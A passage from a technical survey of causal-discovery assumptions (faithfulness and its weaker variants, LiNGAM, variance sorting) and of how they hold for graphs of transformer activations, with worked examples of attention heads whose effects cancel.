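The assumption also excludes weak arrows, even harmless ones. Zhang and Spirtes point out that three independent causes of one variable cannot all have correlations with it above √3/3 (about 0.58). More generally, the squared correlations of independent causes with their effect add up to at most 1. If a component has 100 independent direct causes, at least one has a correlation of 0.1 or less with it, which violates strong faithfulness with λ = 0.1. A transformer component that reads the output of every earlier layer could easily have that many.

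### Letting the minimum shrink as the data grow

A fixed λ is stricter than necessary when the sample is large, so *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) uses a λ that shrinks as the sample size n grows. For a fixed number of variables, λ is of the order of 1/√n, about the size of the sampling error, but it must shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n for the error probability to approach zero. Whether a system meets the assumption therefore depends on how much data the researcher has. For example, a correlation of 0.009 is below 1/√n with 10,000 samples but well above it with a million.

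Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, extended this to cases with more variables than samples. They assume a normal, faithful distribution without hidden common causes, and three limits:

- The number of variables p grows no faster than some power of n.
- The largest number of neighbours of any variable, q, grows no faster than n^(1−b), for some b between 0 and 1.
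- Every nonzero partial correlation is at least c_n, which shrinks no faster than n^(−d) for some d below b/2, and all of them stay below a fixed bound under 1.

The probability that PC finds exactly the right set of undirected edges is then 1 − O(exp(−Cn^(1−2d))), for some positive constant C. According to Spirtes and Zhang, the result extends to the whole equivalence class.

Uhler and colleagues give the required λ as roughly √(q log p / n). For 64 features with eight neighbours each and 300 samples, this is 0.33, ignoring a constant factor. These figures are similar to those for the GPT-2 Medium graphs of Meherab and colleagues, whose features average seven or eight neighbours. Their method isn't PC and needs different assumptions, but PC would have this guarantee on such data only if every real dependence had a partial correlation of at least roughly a third in absolute value.

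Kalisch and Bühlmann set PC's significance level to α_n = 2(1 − Φ(√n c_n/2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function and c_n is the smallest real dependence. This again places the cut-off halfway between zero and c_n, but c_n is unknown in practice, and they describe the choice as non-constructive. Although a finite sample can show that a partial correlation is larger than λ, it can't show that the correlation is exactly zero rather than slightly below λ, so the researcher has to get λ from something other than the data.

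Uhler and colleagues define a restricted version of the assumption, which applies the minimum only to partial correlations between neighbouring variables, with limited conditioning sets, and between pairs that share a neighbour. This version is enough for PC to be consistent and, they argue, essentially necessary.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the causal order. Suppose three variables have arrows X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃ and X₂ → X₃, with coefficients a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ and noise terms of variance 1. PC may test whether X₁ and X₂ are independent given their common effect X₃, which they are if a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃. If a₁₂ is 0.36 and the other two coefficients are 0.6, PC then deletes the real edge X₁ → X₂. A researcher who knows the order never needs that test. Uhler and colleagues note that the problem then reduces to checking whether each coefficient is zero, and faithfulness isn't needed.

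### Splitting faithfulness in two

*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) separates the two ways PC uses faithfulness. To delete edges, PC needs *adjacency-faithfulness*, the assumption that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever other variables one conditions on. To find colliders, it needs *orientation-faithfulness*, which concerns triples A–B–C where A and C are not neighbours. A and C must be dependent given every set that contains B if B is a collider, and given every set that doesn't contain B if it is not.

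Ramsey and colleagues observed that if adjacency-faithfulness holds, failures of orientation-faithfulness can be detected from the data. Their example is a chain A → B → C in which A and C are independent both with and without conditioning on B. This can easily happen when B is a vector, since an attention head A might write to one direction of B while a later neuron C reads only an unrelated direction. A then influences B and B influences C, but A has no effect on C. PC finds A and C independent without conditioning on B, infers a collider at B, and reverses the second arrow.

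Their modified algorithm, *conservative PC*, tests A and C given all subsets of A's possible parents and all subsets of C's. It then looks at the sets that make A and C independent:

- If none of them contains B, it orients the triple as a collider.
- If all of them contain B, it marks the triple as a non-collider.
- If some contain B and others don't, it marks the triple as ambiguous and draws no conclusion from it.

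If the independences are known exactly, the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness guarantee that every edge and arrowhead in the algorithm's output is correct. If full faithfulness holds, the algorithm gives the same answer as PC once the sample is large enough. In simulations with faithful distributions, it drew significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC and was almost as fast. Ramsey and colleagues suggest that weak arrows make some triples nearly violate orientation-faithfulness, which is enough to mislead PC at realistic sample sizes.

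The weaker assumption also suits graphs whose nodes are whole layers or heads. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) shows that adjacency-faithfulness carries over from single variables to groups, and that violations inside a group don't matter. Conservative PC remains correct for these graphs if its independence tests work on vectors.

None of this helps when two paths from X to Y cancel. X and Y are then neighbours but independent, which adjacency-faithfulness excludes.

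### Choosing the sparsest graph

*Frugality*, also called the sparsest Markov representation assumption, states that the true graph and its Markov equivalents have fewer arrows than any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition with the true distribution. It is weaker than faithfulness because an accidental independence violates it only if a graph from another equivalence class also satisfies the Markov condition and has no more arrows than the true graph.

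In both earlier examples of cancellation, however, a wrong graph with fewer arrows fits as well as the true one, so assuming frugality leads to the wrong graph. When two paths between X and Y cancel, the wrong graph is a collider with two arrows, while the true graph has three. In the four-variable example, the wrong graph has three arrows and the true one has five.

Weaker assumptions than faithfulness cannot restore uniform consistency either. Adjacency-faithfulness and frugality allow every faithful distribution, including all those in the 2003 proofs, so they also need a minimum-size condition. Uhler and colleagues mention a penalised-likelihood method that is consistent in high dimensions without strong faithfulness, but it needs its own minimum-size condition, the "permutation beta-min condition". They note that it is hard to determine how this condition relates to strong faithfulness.

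### Tying the minimum to the size of the effect

A researcher who can tolerate missing weak arrows needs only to exclude strong effects that leave weak traces. Zhang and Spirtes proposed such an assumption, the *k-Constraint*:

|ρ(a,b | C)| ≥ k·|μ_ab| for every set C,

where μ_ab is the direct effect between a and b, with all variables scaled to variance 1. A small partial correlation then implies a small effect. Zhang and Spirtes remark that social scientists who drop insignificant variables from a regression, and interpret the rest causally, seem to rely on something like it.

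The drawback is that the algorithm must sometimes return "no decision". In the graph X → Z ← Y, Z → W, the data identify the effect of Z on W only because X and Y form a collider at Z. If the arrows into Z are too weak to detect, the data can't identify this effect, even if the arrow from Z to W is strong. Zhang and Spirtes therefore have the algorithm return "no decision" when the correlation of either X or Y with Z is below a fixed threshold. The guarantee also requires that there are no hidden common causes.

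Spirtes and Zhang later weakened the assumption further, to *k-triangle-faithfulness*. It applies only to triangles, meaning three variables X, Y and Z with an arrow between each pair. If e(X–Z) is the coefficient of the arrow between X and Z, they require

|ρ(X,Z | W)| ≥ k·|e(X–Z)|

for every set W without Y if Y is a non-collider on the path X–Y–Z, and for every set W that contains Y if it is a collider.

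The smoking example becomes a triangle if the researcher records the common cause. An effect of 0.72 then comes with a correlation of 0.009, which violates the assumption for any k above 0.0125. The assumption allows an effect of 0.001 with a correlation of 0.001 for any k up to 1, although strong faithfulness with λ = 0.01 would exclude it.

The *Edge Estimation* algorithm of Spirtes and Zhang works as follows:

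1. Delete edges and classify triples much as conservative PC does, but using every possible conditioning set. Classify a triple only if the tests show a clear contrast between the partial correlations that should be zero and those that shouldn't. A parameter L sets how large the contrast must be.
2. Check whether every graph compatible with the result satisfies the Markov condition. If not, return "Unknown" for every pair of variables.
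3. Otherwise, report a coefficient of zero for each missing edge. If all of a variable's edges have directions, regress it on its parents to estimate their coefficients. Return "Unknown" for the remaining edges.

For linear models with normal noise and a fixed number of variables, they proved that, for every δ > 0, the worst-case probability that any reported coefficient is off by more than δ goes to zero as the sample grows. They also assume that each variable has a variance of at least J > 0 given all the others, which excludes variables that the others completely determine, and that partial correlations stay below a fixed bound less than 1.

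Missing a weak arrow is harmless here because its true coefficient is close to the reported zero. Missing a strong one matters, but step 2 will usually detect it, because an arrow with coefficient b always produces a partial correlation of at least |b|√J given a suitable set of variables. A missing edge can also make a triangle look like an open triple and give another arrow the wrong direction. But under the k-triangle assumption, if X and Z look independent given one of the relevant sets, the coefficient between them is at most 1/k times a small correlation. The contrast in step 1 is then too small, and the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous.

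The guarantee can be uninformative in practice, because if every pair of variables is joined by an arrow and the order is unknown, all the coefficients are "Unknown". Checking every conditioning set is infeasible for 64 features, and tests with large conditioning sets have low power. Spirtes and Zhang say it isn't clear that their assumption is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness.

Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, extended the result to nonlinear models. Wang replaces the coefficient with the largest change in Y's distribution that a change in X can produce while Y's other parents stay fixed. Wang also requires that conditional distributions change smoothly and that their densities stay above a positive minimum. The algorithm estimates the distribution of some variables given their parents and returns "Unknown" for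 the others. The thesis also covers systems with feedback, but under different constraints, so this uniform consistency result doesn't apply to them.

### Directions from non-Gaussian noise

In linear models with non-Gaussian noise, it is possible to find the direction of causal arrows without assuming faithfulness. Let X and e be independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and let Y = X + e. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual e, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves the residual (X − e)/2, which is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so the data fit X → Y and not Y → X. If X and e were Gaussian with equal variance, both residuals would be independent of the predictor, and the data would fit either direction.

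LiNGAM, an algorithm that Wang describes, applies this idea to any number of variables. Every variable is a weighted sum of the independent noise terms. Independent component analysis can recover those terms if at most one of them is Gaussian. LiNGAM then looks for a causal order consistent with the weights.

LiNGAM works even when paths cancel. In the first example of cancellation, Z = 2X + e₁ and Y = 2X − Z + e₂, so X and Y are independent. If the noise is non-Gaussian, LiNGAM can recover e₂ = Y − 2X + Z. Solving this for Y gives the arrows from X and Z into Y, with the right coefficients.

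When a common cause is hidden, the method may be unable to determine even the sign of an effect. In the smoking example, suppose all the noise is non-Gaussian and Z is hidden, with b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8. When X's own noise raises X by 1, Y rises by b = 0.72. When Z raises X by 1, Y changes by b + c/a = −0.17. Unlimited data would determine both numbers but not which one comes from Z, because swapping the roles of Z and X's noise gives a model that fits equally well. The effect of X on Y could therefore be either 0.72 or −0.17.

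Estimating more sources than recorded variables is also hard in practice. According to Wang, methods for this usually make strong assumptions about the sources' distributions, which real data may violate. Without a further assumption, LiNGAM's guarantee is only pointwise, because noise can be arbitrarily close to Gaussian.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: no accidental independences | Pointwise consistency | Markov equivalence class |
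| λ-strong faithfulness: every dependence exceeds λ | Uniform consistency, even with hidden common causes | Equivalence class, or a less specific graph if there may be hidden causes |
| Shrinking λ: every dependence exceeds about √(q log p / n) | Error probability goes to zero even with more variables than samples | Equivalence class |
| Adjacency-faithfulness: neighbours are always dependent | Pointwise consistency | Graph with some triples marked ambiguous |
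| Frugality: no graph outside the true class fits with as few arrows | Pointwise consistency | Class of the sparsest graph |
| k-triangle-faithfulness: dependences in triangles are at least k times the coefficient | Uniform consistency of reported coefficients, without hidden causes | Some coefficients, "Unknown" for the rest |
| Wang's version for smooth nonlinear models | Uniform consistency, without hidden causes | Some conditional distributions, "Unknown" for the rest |
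| Linear model, at most one Gaussian noise term | Pointwise consistency, without hidden causes | Fully directed graph with coefficients |

### Whether cancellation is a coincidence

All of these assumptions except the last limit how causal paths can cancel, so their plausibility depends on how common cancellation is. The usual defence of faithfulness is the measure-zero argument. Each accidental independence corresponds to an equation in the coefficients, such as b + ac = 0, whose solutions form a surface with no volume. Pearl's related defence is based on stability. A slight change in the coefficients destroys an accidental independence but not one that the graph implies.

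The measure-zero argument works if nothing coordinates the coefficients. Weinberger (2018) describes two objections to the argument. Cartwright and Hoover argue that cancellation is probable when a policymaker is trying to produce it. Andersen makes a similar point about organisms, which keep quantities such as body temperature near an equilibrium. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen argues that such mechanisms are highly likely to violate faithfulness in complex evolved systems.

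Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that works like an idealised thermostat. In a room with such a thermostat, the weather and the heater both affect the temperature, and the temperature controls the heater. The correlation between heater and weather was −0.999, although neither directly affects the other. Temperature had a correlation of 0.002 with the heater and 0.043 with the weather, both indistinguishable from zero in this simulation. An algorithm that relies on correlations would connect the heater to the weather and leave out the temperature. Kennaway found that such patterns persist when the controller's parameters change, so the stability defence doesn't apply, and more data doesn't help.

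Kennaway's system contains a feedback loop, which a causal graph without cycles cannot represent and a single pass through a neural network does not have. But compensation can also occur without feedback. If an outdoor sensor controls the heating, the weather affects the room both directly and through the heater, and an engineer can tune the heater so that the two effects nearly cancel. This balance is fragile without feedback, and something, such as a network's training, has to keep the coefficients tuned.

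Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference* (2008), reply that some common counterexamples affect only the testable part of faithfulness, but they concede that some common defences of faithfulness don't justify that part. Researchers can detect the violation in the chain where A has no effect on C, because no graph faithfully fits its independences. They can't detect the violation in the heating system with the outdoor sensor if its two paths cancel exactly. Weather and temperature are then independent, which faithfully fits a different graph where they are separate causes of the heater's setting. If the compensating path ran through two recorded variables instead of one, the violation would be detectable because the true graph would contain no triangle.

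According to *The three faces of faithfulness* (2015), faithfulness also allows algorithms to run faster and to reach the right answer reliably with smaller samples. These advantages are not evidence that the assumption holds.

Even if exact cancellation is a coincidence, near-cancellation may not be rare. Andersen points out that systems that only nearly violate faithfulness can cause the same problems for inference. In the geometric picture of Uhler and colleagues, strong faithfulness thickens each surface into a slab with positive volume. Zhang and Spirtes answer that for any given graph and smooth prior, a small enough λ makes the probability of landing in a slab arbitrarily low. But the required sample size grows as 1/λ², so a λ ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much data. The number of surfaces also grows quickly with the number of variables. Three fully connected variables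 have six surfaces, and 64 variables can have up to 2,016 × 2⁶², or about 10²².

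## Calculations and simulations of how often the assumptions fail

Strong faithfulness excludes all models at or near exact cancellation. The fraction of possible models it excludes depends on the shape of the graph, and for some graphs it is close to one.

### The volume near the surfaces

Uhler and colleagues studied linear models in which every noise term has variance 1 and every arrow's coefficient is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each model is then a point in a cube with one dimension per arrow, and the proportion of models that violate strong faithfulness is the proportion of the cube's volume inside the layers.

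Three variables with the arrows X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃ and X₂ → X₃ give an ordinary three-dimensional cube. Six surfaces run through it, and all of them pass through the centre. Three are flat sheets on which one coefficient is zero. The other three curve like saddles:

- a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0, where X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated
- a₁₂ − a₁₃a₂₃ = 0, where X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated given X₃
- a₂₃(1 + a₁₂²) + a₁₂a₁₃ = 0, where X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated

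With λ = 0.1, the layer around each surface takes up roughly a tenth of the cube, though the layers overlap. In larger and denser graphs, the surfaces' equations also have higher degrees, so the surfaces can bend more and their layers can fill more of the cube.

Uhler and colleagues also derived a general upper bound on the violating proportion, but it contains constants that they could not compute. For three families of graphs with p variables they found explicit lower bounds:

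- In a tree, where all arrows lead away from a root, at least 1 − (1−λ)^(p−1) of the models violate strong faithfulness.
- If the edges form a single loop when one ignores their directions, the exponent rises to p + (p−1)(p−2)/2.
- If one source influences p−2 middle variables, which all influence one sink, the exponent is (p−2)(2^(p−3) + 1).

The table applies these formulas to ten variables. Its last row comes from simulations with 10,000 random graphs per setting.

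| Graph with ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 0.9% |
| Single loop | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| Source, eight middle variables, sink | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | at least 64% |
| Random graph, two neighbours per variable on average | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

The graph with the source and sink often violates the assumptions because it has many overlapping loops, and paths can cancel in any of them. It isn't especially dense, with only 16 of the 45 possible arrows. In the simulations, the proportion of violations rose with both the number of variables and the density of the graph.

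These proportions limit how many variables the PC algorithm can handle as the sample size n grows. For most models to satisfy the assumption, the number of variables in a tree must grow more slowly than √(n/log n), even if no variable has many neighbours. The number must grow more slowly than (n/log n)^(1/4) in a single loop, and more slowly than log n in the graph with a source and sink.

### Weak arrows or cancelling paths

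Many of these violations might only reflect weak, harmless arrows, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the check with all coefficients at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero. This greatly reduced the violations in trees, where effects can't cancel, and reduced them less in single loops. It made hardly any difference in graphs with a source and sink or in dense random graphs.

Strong arrows don't prevent the assumptions from failing, because their effects can cancel too. In an example from *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025), the arrows X → Y and Y → Z both have coefficient b and the arrow X → Z has coefficient −b², so X and Z are uncorrelated however large b is. The paper also compares its method with PC on random graphs, and notes that such cancellations become more likely as the number of variables grows when the coefficients have random signs.

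*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) defines a version of strong faithfulness for experimental data. In linear models, this version fails only if some arrow's own coefficient is below λ, so it can be used to estimate the share of violations due to weak arrows. A random graph with ten variables and two neighbours each has about ten arrows. If their coefficients are uniform, at least one is below 0.01 in about 10% of models. About 90% of models violate the ordinary version at that λ, so most violations have a cause other than weak arrows.

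Some of these violations occur because an influence fades along a long path, and these cannot by themselves make PC delete a true arrow. But when Uhler and colleagues considered only the partial correlations between neighbouring variables that PC needs to detect, the proportion of violations fell only slightly.

Whether the researcher knows the order of the variables matters more. The additional surfaces in the bounds for loops and for graphs with a source and sink all come from tests that condition on the last variable. These tests are unnecessary when the order is known, so the bounds apply to algorithms that must infer it.

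### Random nonlinear models

Olko and colleagues asked whether nonlinear models have the same problem. They generated random graphs and made each variable a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. The functions were small neural networks with random weights.

The true λ of such a model has no simple formula, so they estimated it from data. They computed a rank-based partial correlation for every pair of variables and every conditioning set. They then found the cut-off that best distinguished pairs that are d-separated in the true graph from pairs that are not, and used it as the estimate of λ.

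For graphs with six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the models satisfied strong faithfulness with λ = 0.03, and about 20% with λ = 0.1. As in linear models, the proportion was lower for graphs with more variables or arrows.

The estimates are rough. When Olko and colleagues drew ten datasets of 10,000 samples from the same model, estimates above 0.1 typically varied by 11% of their value, and those below 0.01 by 70%. The estimate can also be too high, because strong faithfulness allows no exceptions, while even the best cut-off may misclassify some pairs.

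Their main experiment tested whether better search could make up for small samples. They generated 90 datasets from graphs with five variables. For each variable and each possible set of parents, they trained separate neural networks to predict the variable's distribution, using the same architecture that had generated the data. They then scored all 29,281 possible graphs by how well each fitted the data, minus a penalty for the number of arrows. Scoring every graph is far too slow when there are more variables, but it ensures that any mistakes come from the scores and not from the search.

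| Samples | Graphs recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

"Recovered" here means that the best-scoring graph was in the right Markov equivalence class. The average result had just under two edge errors at both 2,500 and 8,000 samples. Olko and colleagues report an average of 8.4 edges, which makes nearly a quarter of them wrong. But they also say they generated the graphs with five expected edges, in which case the share would be closer to 40%.

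The models with a low estimated λ needed the most data. The estimate was around 0.2 for models that the method recovered from 20 samples, and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000.

In ten models examined more closely, additional data still helped, even though the number of recovered graphs had almost stopped rising. With 800 samples, an average of 45.5 wrong graphs scored significantly better than the best graph in the true class. The average fell to 7.1 with 2,500 samples and 1.3 with 8,000. But the method returns the wrong answer if even one wrong graph scores better.

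### Four published neural methods

Olko and colleagues also tested four published methods that use neural networks to learn causal graphs. All four search using continuous optimisation and a penalty on cycles, much like NOTEARS. DCDI and SDCD return one graph, while BayesDAG and DiBS return a probability distribution over graphs. Each cell in the table gives the average structural Hamming distance from the true equivalence class, followed by the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of reported edges that are right with the share of true edges found, and has a maximum of 1.

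| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 5.7; 0.60 | 16.9; 0.52 | 45.9; 0.73 |
| BayesDAG | 3.9; 0.78 | 18.3; 0.56 | 51.7; 0.59 |
| DiBS | 2.6; 0.85 | 16.9; 0.61 | 68.0; 0.23 |
| SDCD | 5.4; 0.60 | 20.9; 0.54 | 62.8; 0.55 |

DiBS was the best method with five variables and the worst with 30. More data didn't reliably help. With ten variables, DCDI stopped improving after about 250 samples and DiBS after about 800.

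Across 90 models with ten variables, the methods made fewer errors when the estimated λ was higher. The rank correlation was moderate (−0.46), so other things also affect how hard a model is. In the preprint, Olko and colleagues conclude that neural networks can't reliably distinguish real causal relationships from absent ones in finite samples. In the version published at a conference in 2025, they more specifically blame errors in estimating the likelihood score, and they limit the claim about faithfulness violations to methods that use a penalised likelihood. They still conclude that the field needs a "paradigm shift", which is a broad conclusion to draw from small random graphs with random functions.

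### Methods that do better

Two papers from November 2026 both confirm that near-violations are common and describe methods that handle some of them. Jahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear models with ten variables, compared the results of independence tests with the true graphs, and found that violations of the usual forms of faithfulness were very common.

Their own condition rarely failed. It concerns arrows that become undetectable after conditioning on all the other variables, because paths through common effects cancel them. The condition fails only if m or more such arrows form a group descending from a single variable, where m is a parameter, and violations were already rare at m = 2. This condition is enough for their modified PC algorithm to control false discoveries.

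The algorithm produces a less informative graph, however. Jahn and colleagues ran it on 10,000 samples from a light tunnel, a physical device with 11 measured variables and a known causal graph. It was about as accurate as the standard algorithms but left the direction of many edges ambiguous. They note that intervening on two of the variables would settle most of these directions.

Kugler and colleagues compared methods on linear models with 50 variables, 1,000 samples and non-Gaussian noise. The errors of FLOP, a method that uses only the correlations to search for the graph with the best penalised fit, rose rapidly as the graphs became denser. A better search would not have helped, because the true graph no longer had the best penalised fit. Kugler and colleagues suggest that each partial correlation tends to shrink when variables have more parents, which brings the models closer to violating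 strong faithfulness.

DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, performed much better on the dense graphs because it also uses the shape of the noise, but it failed when the noise was close to Gaussian. Nobody has worked out how many samples it needs for a given departure from Gaussian noise. The volume calculations are therefore strong evidence against methods based on partial correlations, but provide little evidence about methods that use other information.

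### Sorting variables by variance

Many causal discovery methods do much better than this on simulated data, but some of those results come from an accident of how researchers simulate the data. Suppose A has variance 1, B = 1.5A + noise with variance 1, and C depends on B in the same way. Then B has variance 3.25 and C has variance 8.3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

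Reisach and colleagues measure this with *varsortability*, the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At a value of 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0.5, the variances carry no information about the order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear simulations they studied, which follow common practice. Their baseline method, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, matched NOTEARS on these simulations.

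NOTEARS benefits from the same pattern because it minimises squared prediction errors. In the example with A and B, the graph A → B leaves all of A's variance and only the noise in B unexplained, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. The reversed graph leaves all of B's variance and part of A's unexplained, for a total of 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56. NOTEARS therefore favours the correct direction, which has the smaller total.

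If the researcher records A in units ten times smaller, A's variance becomes 100. The correct graph then leaves a total of 101 and the reversed graph only 34, so the arrow flips even though only the units have changed. If both variables have variance 1, the two totals are equal and the fit doesn't favour either direction.

Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, found the same problem in a simulation with four variables. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow after they standardised the variables. LiNGAM found the correct graph both times.

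The pattern may be weaker in real data. On a set of protein measurements, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of only 0.57, and neither NOTEARS nor its competitors consistently performed better. But Kugler and colleagues cite evidence that some real data do have such patterns, in which case methods could legitimately use them.

*Composable Causality* (2026) reports the same problem in its own time-series benchmark, which has an average varsortability of 0.93. Sorting by variance achieved an F1 score of 0.93 on this benchmark, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series.

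Standardising the data removes the differences in variance, but *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) showed that the share of a variable's variance explained by the other variables can also reveal the causal order. The strength of this pattern depends on the simulation method and the type of graph, according to *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024). One proposed fix is to standardise each variable while generating the data. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that this largely works for sparse graphs but reverses the pattern in denser ones. According to Kugler and colleagues, the fix also moves the models closer to the surfaces of exact cancellation.

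Random graphs can also make a method look good because many of them belong to small Markov equivalence classes, so a method that finds the right class gets most edge directions right even if it guesses the rest. In one comparison, FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM on random graphs for this reason but lost on simple chains, where FLOP had to guess the direction of every edge.

This matters for graphs of SAE features because their scale is partly a convention. Doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but quadruples the feature's variance. In a NOTEARS-style fit to a single layer, like that of Meherab and colleagues, researchers can't use the order of computation to correct an edge's direction if it depends on scaling. A simple check is to rescale the features and refit the graph.

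### Random weights and trained weights

The volume calculations and the simulations use random coefficients, but a language model's weights come from training. The results therefore don't give the probability that a particular trained network violates strong faithfulness.

Even the claim that exact violations have probability zero depends on how one draws the models. A 2025 survey, *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks*, illustrates this with three variables A, B and D. If one draws random probabilities for the graph B → D ← A, the result is faithful with probability one. If one instead draws from the distributions in which A is independent of B and also of D, with probability one no causal graph is faithful to the result. For example, A and B could be fair coins, with D recording whether they match.

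The frequency of near-violations also depends on the distribution chosen for the coefficients. Uhler and colleagues point out that coefficients concentrated around zero would produce more near-violations than uniform coefficients, and coefficients close to −1 or 1 would produce fewer.

The random models show that near-cancellation is common in graphs with many overlapping paths, even when every arrow is strong and the coefficients are not coordinated. This weakens the argument that faithfulness is reasonable to assume because cancellation would be a coincidence, especially for transformers, which have many such paths.

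Training could make cancellation more common, as with the attention heads that appear to remove earlier outputs. It could also make cancellation rarer, by strengthening the few connections that matter for a task and leaving the rest negligible. The important part of the graph would then be sparse, with strong arrows.

Benchmarks have a similar limitation. Reisach and colleagues attribute the growth of variance along the causal order to drawing each coefficient independently, which makes an ancestor's contributions unlikely to cancel. A trained network's weights are not independent, so a method's success on such benchmarks is weak evidence that it will work on activations. Olko and colleagues acknowledge that real data may behave differently from their random networks, and call for tests on real systems with known causal graphs.

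## Which premises of the theorem hold for activations

In the 2003 theorems, large effects can go undetected either because the order of the variables is unknown or because there may be hidden common causes. Neither has to be true of a neural network, because its designers fixed the order of computation and a researcher with access to the model can record every component. But each layer is an exact function of the layers before it, and a component can depend on thousands of continuous variables at once. The theorems' positive results exclude both of these properties.

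### Two heads that nearly cancel

Suppose an attention head A writes a number a, with variance 1, to the residual stream. A later head B cancels most of it by writing b = −0.95a + e, where e comes from B's other inputs and has variance 0.01. The model's output is y = a + b + u, where u has variance 1. Suppose also, for now, that a, e and u are independent.

The direct effect of a on y is 1. The total effect is only 0.05, because raising a by 1 also lowers b by 0.95.

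The correlation between a and y is 0.05/√1.0125, or about 0.05. With 1,000 samples, PC's first, unconditional test of this pair misses the correlation about two times in three at the 5% level. The correlation between b and y is even weaker, at −0.04, so when PC deletes the edge between a and y, it nearly always deletes the one between b and y too. The resulting graph connects the two heads to each other but not to the output.

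A regression of y on both heads does much better. The standard error for the effect of a is

1 / (√1000 × 0.105) ≈ 0.30,

where 0.105 is the standard deviation that a still has for a given value of b. The estimate is therefore about 1 ± 0.3, and a test detects the effect in about 91% of samples. The regression would work almost as well if B removed all of a, so that b = −a + e. In that case a and y would be uncorrelated and faithfulness would fail, but the standard error would only rise to 0.32.

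Activations are easy to record, which helps PC somewhat. When B removes 95% of a, the unconditional test reaches 80% power with about 3,200 samples, which is a manageable number of prompts. If B removes 99.5%, the test needs about 317,000 samples for the same power, while the regression needs no more than before.

### What a known order provides

The regression is valid because y comes after both heads. If b came after y, b could be a collider between a and y and should not be in the regression.

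The layer order helps only if the method uses it to choose what to condition on. If a researcher runs PC and uses the layer order only to direct the arrows, PC still begins with the unconditional test and deletes the edge between a and y.

A method that makes full use of the order takes each component X in turn, looks for the smallest set of earlier components that makes X independent of the other earlier ones, and draws an arrow to X from each member of that set. The resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition, and it is the only minimal graph for that order if no component has two different smallest sets.

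Suppose that {A, C} and {B, C} were both smallest sets for X. Then X would be independent of B given A and C, and independent of A given B and C. The *intersection property* states that X is then independent of A and B together given C, so C alone would have been enough. The property holds if every combination of values of A and B can occur with every value of C. With C fixed, changing A leaves the distribution of X the same, because X doesn't depend on A once B and C are fixed. Changing B also leaves it the same, for the same reason, so the distribution is the same for every pair of values of A and B. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that the property holds for strictly positive densities but can fail when the variables have no joint density.

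With full support, the minimal graph is also the causal graph. If changing one parent of X while holding the others fixed changes the distribution of X, conditioning on a set that omits this parent can't make X independent of the rest. Faithfulness isn't needed, as in linear models with a known order. Knowing the order also rules out the wrong graph in the earlier four-variable example, where PC reversed the arrow between Z and W.

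A transformer's architecture gives the order of the layers, and of the attention block and MLP within each layer, but not an order among the heads of one layer. This partial order is enough to learn a graph that spans several layers, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't influence each other. *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs from Partial Orderings* (2024) shows that a partial order is in general not enough to learn the full graph, because variables in the same layer may influence each other.

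It doesn't help with a graph of features from a single layer, like the one for GPT-2 Medium. The correct graph of such features has no arrows, because their dependences come from earlier layers, which the graph leaves out.

Layer order can also differ from causal order when a model generates text. Each new token depends on the last layer's output at the previous position, and the first layer then processes that token. If a researcher averages activations over generated tokens, later layers have therefore influenced earlier ones.

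CircuitLasso, Yin and colleagues' sparse regression, uses the order correctly, but its penalty can bring back the cancellation problem. Suppose a regression minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|α| + |β|), where α and β are the coefficients of a and b. When both coefficients have their true value of 1, the penalty is 2λ. Setting β to 0 and α to 0.05 reduces the penalty to 0.05λ and raises the mean squared error by only 1%. Even with unlimited data, the regression drops head B once λ exceeds about 0.005 and shrinks A's coefficient below 0.05. With 1,000 samples, chance correlations are typically around 0.03, so a penalty strong enough to exclude irrelevant components will also remove B.

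Yin and colleagues describe their graph as a conservative map of the strongest dependencies among the recorded components. In this example, however, the penalty removes an effect about as large as everything else that influences the output. The penalty keeps a head only if it adds enough to the prediction of y, and heads that nearly cancel add little.

### Hidden causes in a graph of selected features

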